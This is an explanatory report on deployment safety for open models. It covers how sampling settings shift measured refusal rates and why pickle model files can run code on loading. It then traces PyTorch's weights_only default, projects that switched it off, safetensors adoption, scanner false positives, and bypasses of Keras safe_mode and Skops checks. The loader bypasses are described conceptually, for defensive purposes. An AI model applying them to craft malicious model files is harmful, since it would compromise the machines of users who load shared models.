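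A temperature up to about 1.0 seems unlikely to make a model that firmly refuses direct requests much less safe. Deployers need to measure the effect of higher temperatures, or of any temperature on a model that is easy to persuade.

### What this means for safety scores

A published safety score measures a model with particular sampling settings, a particular chat template and a particular system prompt. Many evaluations use greedy decoding because it is easier to reproduce. With greedy decoding, the OLMo model has an unsafe rate of 3.9% on SORRY-Bench. The rate would be similar in a deployment at temperature 0.7, but about twice as high at 1.3.

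Li and colleagues ran all 32 of their open models at the default settings from each publisher's file or vLLM. They argue that most requests use these values, which makes the results more relevant to ordinary deployments. But a difference between two models may then come partly from their settings. Comparing models at one shared temperature would better isolate the effect of the weights but might test a configuration that hardly anyone uses. An evaluator with enough computing time could report both.

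The number of answers per request also matters. Larsen compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority label over five seeds. One answer matched the majority 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but 90.3% at 1.0. Using three answers at 1.0 raised this to only 94.8%. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because each majority included the answers being tested. A majority label can also hide failures, since a model that refuses three times and gives dangerous instructions twice is still labelled "refusal".

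Latif and colleagues got inconsistent results from greedy decoding when they compared methods of safety training. One method looked 3.0 percentage points worse than the starting model in one run and 5.5 points better in a second run with the same recorded settings. They switched to sampling eight answers per request at a temperature of 0.6 for their main comparison.

A deployer's simplest precaution is to set temperature, top-k and top-p explicitly and run the safety test through the same interface customers will use. Setting only the temperature isn't enough, because top-k and top-p can still come from a file the deployer has never opened, as the Qwen2.5-VL case shows.

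## Pickle model files and PyTorch's change of default

The format of a model file affects how safe the file is to load, whereas templates, prompts and sampling settings affect the safety of the model's output. PyTorch, the library behind most open-weight models, used pickle for years and by default did not restrict the code that a file could run. Its maintainers changed that default in January 2025. Some model files then stopped loading, and several projects responded by turning the old behaviour back on.

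### How opening a file can run code

Serialization means writing an object from a program's memory to a file so that a program can rebuild it later. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pickle file as a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, which a small virtual machine inside Python carries out one by one. Many instructions only create simple values, such as numbers or lists. Others import a function by name and call it with arguments from the file.

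These calls have a legitimate purpose. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a model whose tensors (arrays of numbers) are stored in a separate file. When the developer saves the model, pickle records the name of that file and the name of a function that reads it. Opening the pickle later calls that function, which returns the tensors.

Pickle files are dangerous because they can specify which functions to call when they are loaded. Ordinary pickle doesn't check whether a function has anything to do with machine learning, so a malicious file can name one that runs operating-system commands. These commands run during loading, before anyone uses the model, and with the same access as the program that opened the file. People have warned about this publicly since at least 2011. Researchers have since found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an outsider remote control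 of the machine.

### Why PyTorch used pickle anyway

Pickle is convenient. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the library's functions for saving and loading use it by default, so a developer can save several tensors in a Python list, dictionary or custom data structure without designing a file format. The guide calls this especially useful for prototyping, research and training. A checkpoint saved during training often needs to hold other data besides weights, such as the state of the random number generator.

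Since version 1.6, a PyTorch file has been a ZIP archive that stores each block of numbers in its own entry, with a pickle entry describing how the blocks fit together. Most of the file is harmless data, but loading the pickle entry can run code, even if that entry is a tiny part of a file of several gigabytes.

PyTorch recommends saving a model's state dict, a dictionary of named parameters, instead of the whole model object. The developer creates the model from its source code and then loads the saved parameters into it. Rebuilding a state dict requires only a few functions, so a loader can allow those and block everything else.

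### The restricted loader

PyTorch 1.13, released in late 2022, added a restricted loader to `torch.load`. Developers turned it on by setting the `weights_only` argument to True. The loader still reads pickle, but it imports only the functions and types on an allowlist and rejects any others the file refers to.

PyTorch's original code change, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, allowed basic values such as numbers and text, Python's standard lists and dictionaries, and PyTorch's types for tensors and parameters. By version 2.6, PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py* also allowed Python's Counter type and the internal functions that rebuild tensors.

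The loader rejects complete model objects and, by default, NumPy arrays and custom kinds of tensor. The error message identifies the rejected item and suggests either turning off the restriction, which "will likely succeed" but could run arbitrary code, or adding the item to the allowlist for the whole program or one block of code. The message warns users to do either only if they trust the source.

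Another function lists the items in a file that the allowlist doesn't cover, so the user can review them before loading. The list can miss types that the file creates during loading, including some NumPy types. The user must also judge whether each item is safe, and a function's name may not help much if they didn't write its library.

PyTorch also has two environment variables (settings outside the program) for people who can't edit the code that calls torch.load. One forces the restricted loader on every call, even if the code explicitly turns it off. The other restores unrestricted loading, but only for calls that don't set the argument, so it can't override a developer's explicit choice of the restricted loader. The stricter variable was part of the original change, so an organisation could have made restricted loading its own default more than two years before PyTorch did.

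### From option to default

PyTorch 2.4 began to warn developers whose code didn't set `weights_only`. DeepSpeed's *Add explicit parameters for torch.load* quotes the warning, which said that a malicious file could run code and that a future release would change the default to True. DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, responded by setting the argument explicitly. Such a warning can also lead developers to keep the old behaviour after the default changes, because setting the argument to False silences it just as setting it to True does.

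PyTorch's maintainers changed the default in the library's nightly builds, its daily test versions, in November 2024. mikaylagawarecki's announcement, *BC-Breaking Change*, called the old default "inherently unsafe" because pickle can import and execute arbitrary functions. It gave the example of a ByteDance intern who had attacked the company's training by inserting malicious code into model checkpoints. That attack came from inside the company, so even developers who never download a stranger's model may benefit from the restricted loader.

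The announcement predicted that ordinary state dicts would load as before. It told developers who load complete model objects to set the argument to False, and those who load NumPy arrays or custom tensors to extend the allowlist. It said only that the change would "incrementally improve" safety.

PyTorch (2025) released version 2.6 on 29 January and described the new default as an important security improvement that would break some existing code. The change applies only to loading, so torch.save still writes pickle. Developers who pass their own pickle module to torch.load don't get the new default.

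### A flaw in the restricted mode

A malicious file could also run code through the restricted loader (`weights_only=True`) in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry published on 18 April 2025 in a database of flaws in open-source software. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, which the entry rates as critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10.

The flaw therefore affected every release in which the safe mode had been optional. Developers who had followed the advice to turn it on were less protected than they thought until they upgraded PyTorch. The person who found the flaw wrote, in the report reproduced in OSV's *PyTorch*, that developers knew False was unsafe and so relied on True.

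vLLM was one of the projects affected. Its developers had fixed an earlier vulnerability by setting `weights_only` to True. Averlon's page on that vulnerability reproduces a second vLLM advisory, which says that the fix had not worked with versions of PyTorch before 2.6.0.

GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes another flaw, in which a malicious file could corrupt memory through the restricted loader and might be able to run code as a result. The maintainers documented the limits of the restricted mode in October 2025, according to the change history of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. The current manual page, PyTorch's *torch.load*, lists True as the default but still warns users never to load data from an untrusted source.

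Few model hub users can follow that warning strictly, since they often download models from strangers. The new default is still a large improvement. Under the old one, an attacker only had to name a harmful function, and PyTorch would run it as designed. An attacker now has to find a bug in the loader, which the maintainers can fix. The risk is that users will treat the restricted mode as a guarantee. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) includes a survey which suggests that security-oriented labels do encourage such trust.

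### Projects that adopted the safe mode

ONNX Runtime, a program for running models in the ONNX format, set the safe mode explicitly in 2026. In April, onnxruntime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* changed a conversion tool and a script that resumes training. The stated aim was to reduce the risk from an attacker who replaces a checkpoint or persuades someone to download a malicious one. In May, adrianlizarraga (2026) did the same in *Use weights_only=True for remaining torch.load() calls* for the last two `torch.load` calls in the repository, which were in test and support code. The maintainers merged that change.

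Setting `weights_only=True` explicitly probably brought little practical gain. On PyTorch 2.6 or later, the default was already True. On older versions, the explicit setting turns on a loader with a critical flaw, which is better than no restriction but not safe. The setting does let anyone reading the code see which mode it uses.

Transformers had a more serious gap in the code that restores the random number generator when training resumes. The code extended the allowlist but left `weights_only` unset. This was safe on PyTorch 2.6 because of the new default, but versions 2.2 to 2.5 ignored the allowlist and loaded the file without restriction. *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution*, a change from January 2026, sets the argument to True. Users of PyTorch 2.2 to 2.5 still need to upgrade because of the April 2025 flaw.

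A library can thus appear to use a secure default that some of its users don't have, because the protection depends on which version of PyTorch is installed. A library that supports old versions has to set the argument itself.

### Projects that restored the old behaviour

Other developers dealt with the change by setting `weights_only` to False. The developer vviitani-amd proposed this for fairseq, Meta's toolkit for text and speech models, after a language model failed to load under PyTorch 2.6. The stated purpose was to keep the code working as before. The maintainers had not merged the proposal by September 2025.

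A similar proposal for Bark, a model that generates speech and other audio, was still unmerged in January 2026. The error message in *Fix torch checkpoint loading* (ahmetozer27) shows that the loader had stopped at a single NumPy function. Adding that function to the allowlist would have cleared this error and left the other restrictions in place. That might not have been enough, because a file can contain several items that the loader rejects, and the user may have to approve them one after another. Turning off the restriction takes one step and works for every file, which helps explain its appeal.

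aiknownc proposed the same override for nearly every torch.load call in AudioCraft, Meta's audio-generation library. The exception was a demonstration program in which the developers had already set the argument to True.

Some overrides did take effect, including one in Nix, a system for installing software. Nix distributes a modified version of torchsnapshot, a library for saving PyTorch checkpoints. *python3Packages.torchsnapshot* shows the packagers' patch, which rewrites one line so that torchsnapshot loads objects without restriction. A comment in the patch says that torchsnapshot itself needs to adapt to the new default. Until it does, how safely the same version of torchsnapshot loads files can depend on where the user installed it from.

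Retrieval-based-Voice-Conversion's *Pytorch>=2.6 fix* put the override in the code that loads voice models. The override is riskier there than in a test script because people share voice models, and a user may well load one from a stranger.

gimdonghui (2025), in *Fix*, changed a copy of Coqui TTS, a speech-synthesis library, in March. The patch adds the override to a shared loading function, after any settings that the caller supplies. Python raises an error if a call supplies the same argument twice, so a developer who asks this function for the safe mode will now get an error. The patch has turned a default into a fixed setting.

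In all these cases, an application developer can install PyTorch 2.6, read that it restricts loading by default, and still load files without restriction because an intermediate library overrides the default. Neither the developer's own code nor PyTorch's settings would show this. The environment variable that forces restricted loading would override these libraries, but it would also bring back the errors that led to the overrides.

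### Between the two

Some projects kept the new default but let users override it. The default broke a tool in PyTorch Lightning, a framework that organises training code. In March, championsnet (2025) reported that the tool could no longer convert DeepSpeed checkpoints containing anything besides weights. CERT/CC, a centre that publishes software vulnerabilities, also warned about Lightning because it didn't require the safe mode. Lightning AI later let users set the argument through Lightning's own functions, and PyTorch's default applies if they don't. Users can therefore make an exception for one trusted file without removing the restriction for everyone.

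In PyTorch's library for reinforcement learning, checkpoints in the current format load in safe mode by default, while older ones load with safe mode off by default for compatibility, according to PyTorch's *load_checkpoint*. A malicious file in the old format therefore also loads with safe mode off unless the user changes the setting.

No study appears to have counted how many projects turned the restriction off. The closest evidence comes from Kellas and colleagues, who estimated how many models would give developers a reason to do so. They examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that contained models only in pickle format, and compared the functions in each file with PyTorch's default allowlist. In 219 repositories, or 15.4%, at least one file needed a function that the restricted loader refuses. People downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

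The new default should have caused no trouble for the other 84.6%, but libraries usually turn off the restriction for every file they open. The text-processing library flair does so because its models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list. One flair model, which finds names in English text, had over a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues confirmed that it was harmless by reading its instructions and checking them against flair's source code, which is far more work than most users will do.

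Their alternative, PickleBall, creates an allowlist for each library by analysing the library's source code to see what its models legitimately need. In their tests, it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. Blocking about a fifth of harmless models is too many for a default that nobody can override, but a library such as flair could use a tailored list instead of removing the restriction.

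The PyTorch case complicates the argument that adopting secure loading defaults causes little disruption. Montandon and colleagues found that very few notebooks were exposed to NumPy's change of its pickle default. But PyTorch had made pickle the normal way to save a model, so its users had built up years of files containing more than numbers. PyTorch's change was still justified, given the harm a malicious file can do, but it would have been easier before those files existed.

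### Safetensors

A safer loader still has to interpret pickle's instructions. Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in September 2022, has no such instructions and no way to call a function. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which is plain structured text listing details such as each tensor's name and data type. The rest of the file is numbers.

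It also can't store a model's architecture, so the code that builds the model must come from somewhere else, normally a library such as Transformers. Code from the model's own repository brings a separate risk, which the trust_remote_code setting controls.

Hugging Face's conversion tool, which accounted for most early adoptions of safetensors, creates a safetensors copy of a PyTorch model and opens a pull request to add it to the model's repository. The repository's owner can accept (merge) the request or ignore it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* found that the tool had opened requests in 35,094 repositories by August 2024. Owners had merged 13.9% of the requests, and 83.5% were still open. The share merged rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

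The study suggests that owners either distrusted the tool or didn't want to use it. Another likely reason is that anyone can request a conversion of any public model, so many owners may never have looked at a request they hadn't asked for. The few who discussed the change were mainly concerned about whether the converted file worked properly. Some reported corrupted files or worse results, though the study did not test these reports. One developer said the format was less about security than about faster loading. A secure format probably spreads more easily if it is also faster.

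Converting a pickle file is itself risky because the tool has to load the file first. In February 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could take over Hugging Face's conversion service this way. A service that converts strangers' files needs to be isolated from anything valuable, even though its output is safe.

Safetensors became the default format for saving models in Transformers with version 4.35, in November 2023. From then on, saving a model without choosing a format produced a safetensors file. In the adoption study, most of the safetensors files not created by the conversion tool appeared after that month. However, there were only about 18 such additions, and the study covered only repositories created before September 2022, so it provides little evidence of how the default affected new models.

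While preparing version 5 of Transformers, the maintainers removed the option to save models in the older pickle format. This goes further than changing a default, because no setting in the library's saving function now produces a pickle file. A developer who wants one has to use other software, such as torch.save. Already published models are unaffected, and many repositories still have a pickle copy next to the safetensors one.

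In April 2026, Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* announced that the format would move to the foundation that hosts PyTorch and vLLM. The post says that the risk from pickle was acceptable when machine learning was young, but would not be once sharing open models became central to the field. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*, two people from Hugging Face describe the move as a step towards using a safe format "everywhere by default", though PyTorch's own saving function does not yet use one by default.

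### How much pickle remains

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that about 44.9% contained a pickle model. Together these repositories had over 2.1 billion downloads a month, and the number was still rising. They included more than 500 pickle-only models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

The download figure overstates how often people open pickle files. About 1.7 billion of the monthly downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and software such as vLLM uses safetensors when both are available. The remaining downloads, about 400 million, were from repositories with pickle but no safetensors version. This smaller figure better indicates how many downloads could expose someone to pickle, though automated systems account for an unknown share.

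The newest figure is much lower. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The most popular pickle file, published by OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

The figures of 44.9% and 9.3%, a year apart, don't measure a change in pickle's share of the hub, because the two studies covered different repositories. Kellas and colleagues included popular repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues included only new ones. Kellas and colleagues also identified pickle by file extension, whereas Qin and colleagues checked files that lacked a scan result and excluded 580 that didn't need pickle to load. The comparison still suggests that publishers of new models now choose pickle much less often. Older models will keep the format in use for years, because people still download them and their owners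 have little reason to replace files that work.

### Flagged files and proven attacks

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and displays warnings on its site. Several security companies also scan the hub. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models.

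Protect AI says it treats a model's ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can disguise harmful code as something innocent. That is a reasonable policy for a company deciding which files to block, but it means the total of 51,700 doesn't show how many files are malicious. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* also notes that code inside model files is not always malicious.

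JFrog (2025), another security company, analysed all the Hugging Face models that pickle scanning had marked as unsafe and judged more than 96% of them to be false positives. A common cause was a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Attackers can use it to reach a dangerous function, but image-recognition models use it for ordinary purposes. JFrog had an interest in reporting a high figure because it was promoting its own scanner, which it said would eliminate these false alarms. It also reported 25 malicious models that other scanners had missed.

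Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, provide more independent evidence that supports JFrog's figure. They ran four scanners on 10,000 models and checked every flagged model by hand. Only 8 of the 565 flagged models were malicious, so 98.6% were false positives.

Ali and Case also built a tool that opens each model in a controlled environment and monitors what the model does. The table compares the tool's results with the other counts. A dash means the source doesn't give a comparable figure.

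| Source and period | Models scanned | Models flagged | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 4.47 million versions | 51,700 | – |
| Ali and Case, sample checked by hand, 2026 | 10,000 | 565 | 8 |
| Ali and Case, March to May 2026 | 105,000 | – | 41 |
| Ali and Case, later scan to August 2026 | 224,164 | – | 105 |

In the last two rows, roughly one model in 2,100 to 2,600 was malicious. Ali and Case describe only four of the 146 models as real-world malware, which is less than one in 50,000 of the models scanned. Many of the others were probably tests or demonstrations rather than attempts to harm someone, since security researchers also upload files to see whether the hub's scanners will catch them.

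The true number could be higher, because the tool detects only harmful behaviour that occurs while it is monitoring. It found 5 of the 8 malicious models in the hand-checked sample. On a separate benchmark, it detected 47 of 84 models labelled malicious, but 23 of the 37 it missed did nothing harmful when they ran, and some of those only printed a message. Whether such a file counts as malicious depends partly on the definition, which is another reason published counts differ.

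A low rate doesn't make the risk negligible. One of the malware samples had 108 downloads in its first three days, and another had 126 within an hour of upload. Some of these downloads may have come from automated scanners, and nobody has reported how many computers the files harmed. But a single successful attack can expose every password and file the user's program can access.

False alarms also make real attacks easier to miss. In Qin and colleagues' study, the hub's scan labelled 21 of the popular files unsafe, and the results imply that all 21 were harmless. A user who has seen several such warnings on well-known models will probably ignore the next one. Most scanners look for functions on a list of known dangers, so they also miss dangerous functions that aren't on it. PyTorch's restricted loader instead allows only functions on an approved list. Nobody has to judge whether a file is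 malicious, which makes the loader a better default than a warning label, even though it rejects some harmless files.

PyTorch's new default can protect only the programs that use it, however. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found between March and May 2026, only nine were PyTorch files. The other 32 included plain pickle files and files from Joblib, NumPy and scikit-learn. torch.load couldn't open any of these 32, so they were presumably meant for other loading functions, which the new default doesn't affect.

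## Loading modes labelled safe in Keras and Skops

The name of PyTorch's restricted loader, `weights_only`, describes only what the loader accepts. Keras, a library for building neural networks, calls its equivalent `safe_mode`, and Skops, which saves scikit-learn models, offers what its maintainers call "secure persistence". Both protections apply unless the developer overrides them, but in 2025 Digregorio and colleagues found six ways for a malicious file to run code despite them.

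### What the two defaults promise

A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive that contains a model's weights and a description of its layers in JSON, a text format for structured data. Unlike a safetensors file, it usually holds everything Keras needs to rebuild the model in one call. The risky part is the Lambda layer, which lets a developer put their own Python function inside a model. Saving such a model can store compiled Python code in the file, and loading the model can run it. In 2023, Keras 2.13 introduced `safe_mode`, which is on by default and refuses to load Lambda layers that contain code.

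The documented purpose of Keras' `safe_mode` setting is narrower than its name suggests. According to *Whole model saving & loading*, it controls "whether to disallow unsafe lambda deserialization" and applies only to the newer `.keras` format. The page contains no guarantee that a file is safe in other respects.

Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 as an alternative to pickle, the traditional way to save scikit-learn models. A Skops file is also a ZIP archive with a JSON description inside. Before loading a model, Skops checks the types named in the file against an allowlist and stops if any are missing. The developer can then look up the unknown types, check them and approve the acceptable ones.

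Users could once skip this review by loading a file with `trusted=True`, which approved everything, as an older example in the Skops documentation did. The maintainers removed that option in version 0.10 to encourage users to inspect files first, according to the Skops changelog. But the sample code in the current Skops guide gets the list of unknown types and approves the whole list. The guide says that everything on this particular list is safe, and it warns further down against approving a list without checking it. If a developer copies only the code into a program that opens other people's files, the program will approve every type in those files, as `trusted=True` did.

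### How a text file can run code

JSON contains only text, numbers, lists and similar values, which do nothing by themselves. The danger comes when the loader uses them to create Python objects. For example, if a file describes a "Dense" layer with five units, the loader finds the Python class called Dense and calls it with the number 5, which creates an ordinary layer. If the file can name any function on the computer and supply its arguments, the loader will call that function in the same way. Pickle has the same problem, and the only protection is whatever the loader checks before making the call.

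A format that can describe more kinds of object needs more of these checks. A Safetensors file names no functions. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, can safely use JSON because its models share a fixed structure and the library supplies the code. ONNX allows only a limited set of predefined operations. The scikit-learn documentation calls ONNX the "most secure solution", but converting a model to it discards the original Python object, and many scikit-learn models can't be converted.

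Keras and Skops try to restore almost any model in full, which makes them convenient but hard to secure. Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that a truly safe mode "isn't really possible" in Python, because "models are code."

### The six flaws

Three of the flaws were in Keras. In the first, the loader did too little to check the names in a file, so the file could call functions unrelated to machine learning, without using a Lambda layer's stored code. Keras 3.9 then accepted only names from a short list of trusted modules, mainly its own. The second flaw let a file bypass this restriction by misusing functions inside Keras, including one that switched safe mode off during loading. A researcher at JFrog independently reported part of this problem. The maintainers then tightened the checks again and blocked several of the internal functions.

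The third flaw was easy to exploit. Keras still opens models in HDF5, its older format, and these can also contain Lambda layers. When a developer loaded one of these models with `safe_mode=True`, Keras ignored the setting and gave no warning.

This gap was already public. CERT/CC's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) had recommended safe mode as a remedy for malicious Lambda layers but noted that the check did not cover files in older formats. Few readers seem to have understood what this meant in practice. In the report reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), the person who raised the issue describes asking several colleagues, all security researchers, what would happen to an HDF5 file loaded in safe mode. None expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation.

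Two of the three Skops flaws arose because the information Skops showed the user for review didn't fully match what the loader acted on. A user could follow the procedure correctly, approve a harmless type, and still run the attacker's code. Version 0.12.0 fixed both flaws.

The last flaw was in a function that loads a model to help write its model card. If the file was not in the Skops format, the function silently switched to joblib, a loader based on pickle. OSV's *CVE-2025-54886* (2025) lists versions up to 0.12.0 as affected. Since 0.13.0, developers have had to allow pickle explicitly. The old behaviour was an especially bad surprise because someone writing documentation has little reason to think about what the model file might execute.

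The HDF5 and joblib flaws both came from keeping older files usable. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library made a similar compromise for old checkpoints but documented the difference.

### Google's reply and the Keras team's

Google's security team, which coordinates vulnerability reports for Google's open-source projects, marked the HDF5 report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". It said it would no longer treat `safe_mode` as a security boundary, a protection whose failure counts as a vulnerability. "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection," the team wrote. The security team had changed its view after the second Keras flaw, and said the Keras team might disagree.

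Google had taken a similar position in 2024. According to CERT/CC, Google didn't consider malicious Lambda layers a vulnerability because TensorFlow's security policy already treated untrusted models as untrusted code. CERT/CC published its note anyway to give users a reason to upgrade.

The Keras team did acknowledge the HDF5 problem after a private report on GitHub, though the reporter had received no answer from the project's security email address. The reporter had suggested an explicit error whenever someone tried to load an HDF5 file in safe mode. The maintainers instead made safe mode work for this older format in version 3.11.3, so harmless HDF5 files still load. The manual still describes the setting as applying only to the newer format.

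Google's team is probably right that safe mode can't be made reliable enough for files from strangers. That is a good reason to rename the mode, but not to leave the HDF5 flaw unfixed, since an attacker could exploit it with an ordinary Lambda layer. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) better describes safe mode as "intended to restrict" unsafe loading.

### What developers expect from the word "safe"

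Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed practitioners without telling them that the study was about security. Sixty-two people finished the survey, and the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Each rated how comfortable they would be running four short scripts that load a shared model, and gave reasons for any discomfort.

| Setting in the script | Average comfort (out of 10) | Concerned about code execution |
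|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Users are justified in feeling somewhat more comfortable, because both settings block the simplest attacks. Worryingly, only eight respondents still had concerns about code execution with safe mode on, and half of them were cybersecurity specialists. Of the 44 respondents from other fields, 40 had no such concern, although the mode turned out to have several serious flaws.

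The name `safe_mode` may be more helpful when the setting is off. `safe_mode=False` worried 44 people, while PyTorch's `weights_only=False` worried only 28, even though it removes every restriction on pickle. Having to type `safe_mode=False` gives a developer a clear warning, much as vLLM's "trust remote code" option does.

The survey can't show that the names alone caused the difference between the two libraries. The researchers told participants that the stricter PyTorch option required them to supply the model's definition separately, perhaps by importing shared code, which may have made some of them less comfortable. Every participant also rated both versions of each script, which probably drew their attention to the setting.

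The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and direct contact with professionals, and they describe the findings as indicative rather than representative. Statistical tests suggest that the increases for both libraries were unlikely to be chance (p = 3.14 × 10⁻⁹ for Keras and 0.0054 for PyTorch), but the tests don't correct for who chose to respond. The survey is also weak evidence about people who rely on the default, since their code never mentions `safe_mode` and they may not know it exists.

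### Scanners that did not support the format

In the same survey, 39 of the 53 respondents said they would be more comfortable loading models from a hub that scans them, such as Hugging Face. Digregorio and colleagues tested Hugging Face's scanners, with the company's permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. They uploaded 11 files: a demonstration of each flaw, another Keras model with a harmful Lambda layer, and four harmless Keras models. The table shows the results from the two specialised scanners and the label the site displayed.

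| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Label on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Keras flaw | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Second Keras flaw | Suspicious | Still queued | None |
| Keras HDF5 flaw | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops review flaws (two files) | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops model-card flaw | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmful Lambda layer | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
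| Keras, harmless Lambda layer (two files) | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, no Lambda layer (two files) | No issue | No issue | Safe |

The site's two other scanners, a general antivirus program and a pickle scanner, flagged none of the files. Hugging Face displayed the most severe result from any scanner, so it showed a warning for the first Keras flaw, which only Protect AI detected. But one false alarm was also enough to mark a harmless model unsafe.

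The site labelled both harmful Skops files "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format, so none found anything wrong. Protect AI returned "No issue" for a file it had no rules for, which looks the same as a clean result. Hugging Face had created Skops and promoted it as secure, so users had two reasons to trust files that nobody had properly checked. A label such as "format not supported" would have been much more useful.

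Eleven files are too few to estimate the scanners' error rate, and the results date from 2025. In October of that year, VirusTotal (2025) announced a scanning partnership with Hugging Face and named three specialised tools it was adding: picklescan, safepickle and ModelScan. None of them is specific to Skops. ClamAV, the antivirus program in the test, can recognise AI model files as of version 1.5, according to its developer, Cisco. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* now warns that some malicious models on Hugging Face are not marked as dangerous.

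*Beyond F1* (2026) evaluates how many files a scanner covers and how often it finishes, separately from how accurate its verdicts are. By those measures, the Skops result would count as missing coverage instead of a successful scan.

### Fixes and new flaws since the study

The maintainers have fixed all six flaws, but people have kept finding ways around safe mode. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists one advisory for 2024, seven for 2025 and 11 for 2026, not counting withdrawn duplicates. Some concern other parts of Keras, such as functions that unpack archives. At least three of the 2026 advisories describe flaws that could let an attacker run code.

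One of these, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), affected Keras 3.13.0 even with safe mode on. The model loaded normally, and the harmful code ran when someone used it to make a prediction. According to another advisory, safe mode never covered the reading of weights. A malicious weights file could make Keras read other files on the computer and copy their contents into the model.

A flaw published in July 2026 made unsafe loading the default in some of Keras' lower-level functions. These functions leave `safe_mode` unset unless the caller chooses a value, and version 3.14.0 treated "unset" as "off", according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026). The usual loading function sets `safe_mode` to True, so the risk was mainly to programs that call the lower-level functions directly. These programs include commercial products. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12481* says the flaw affects components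 of its OpenShift AI platform.

More advisories don't necessarily mean that Keras has become less safe. Safe mode had no published vulnerabilities before Digregorio and colleagues' first report, most likely because few people had looked for any. But the later reports support Google's doubts about relying on safe mode.

Skops also released security fixes, first in version 0.14.0 on 20 April 2026 (Skops, 2026) and then in version 0.15. One of the later fixes changed a command that updates old files to the current format. Researchers had reported in 2024 that this command used `trusted=True` internally. The maintainers later removed that option from the loading functions, but the command still approved every type that a file declared, so a malicious file could still run code. The command now refuses unfamiliar types unless the user names them. Another fix dealt with a random-number component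 that could call a function named in the file without the review reporting anything.

The Skops guide now opens with advice to load files only from trusted sources, and it fairly says that users can save and load models "[more] securely" than with pickle. MLflow, a tool for tracking and storing trained models, plans to make pickle-free formats the default. Its guide to the change, *Pickle-Free Model format*, is less carefully worded and says that Skops "avoids arbitrary code execution when loading". The change should still improve security, because the current alternative is pickle. But many more people will soon use Skops without having chosen it, and they are unlikely to read its warnings.

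### Slow upgrades

A fix or a safer default helps only people who install it. Digregorio and colleagues counted Keras downloads from 5 to 26 March 2025, the three weeks after version 3.9.0 fixed the first flaw. The new version was the most downloaded, but the next two, 2.15.0 with 1.1 million downloads and 2.13.1 with 900,000, were both from 2023. No other 3.x version passed 500,000.

The researchers present this as a hint, not a rigorous study. Automated downloads also make these counts less reliable, and three weeks is a short time to upgrade. The popularity of two-year-old versions is harder to explain, but moving from Keras 2 to Keras 3 can also require changing other software, so these users may have had good reasons to stay on Keras 2.

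Users of old versions may not get a warning either. OSV's entry for the HDF5 flaw lists only versions 3.0.0 to 3.11.2 as affected, although CERT/CC had described the same gap in version 2.13 and later. A tool that checks installed software against OSV's list could therefore miss the flaw in version 2.15.0. Some fixes have no advisory, including a January 2025 change that stopped Keras from loading pickle data in one rarely used kind of weights file. A bug bounty site had apparently rejected a report of that problem the year before.

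*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites 2018 research by Kula and colleagues which found that many developers were unaware of updates or reluctant to install them, even when a security advisory existed. It also cites research which found that developers return to an older version when a new release causes problems, so waiting can be sensible. Some projects now wait before adopting any new release, in case an attacker has tampered with it. This can also delay a security fix released without an advisory, because it looks like any other release.

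Old versions can also spread through Docker images, which bundle a program with the software it needs. *Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt* (2026), a review of research on outdated software, reports that nearly 70% of popular images that build on another image had inherited an outdated one, with a median lag of 5.63 months. A developer who deploys a model in such an image could get an old loader without choosing its version, though the finding is not specific to machine learning.

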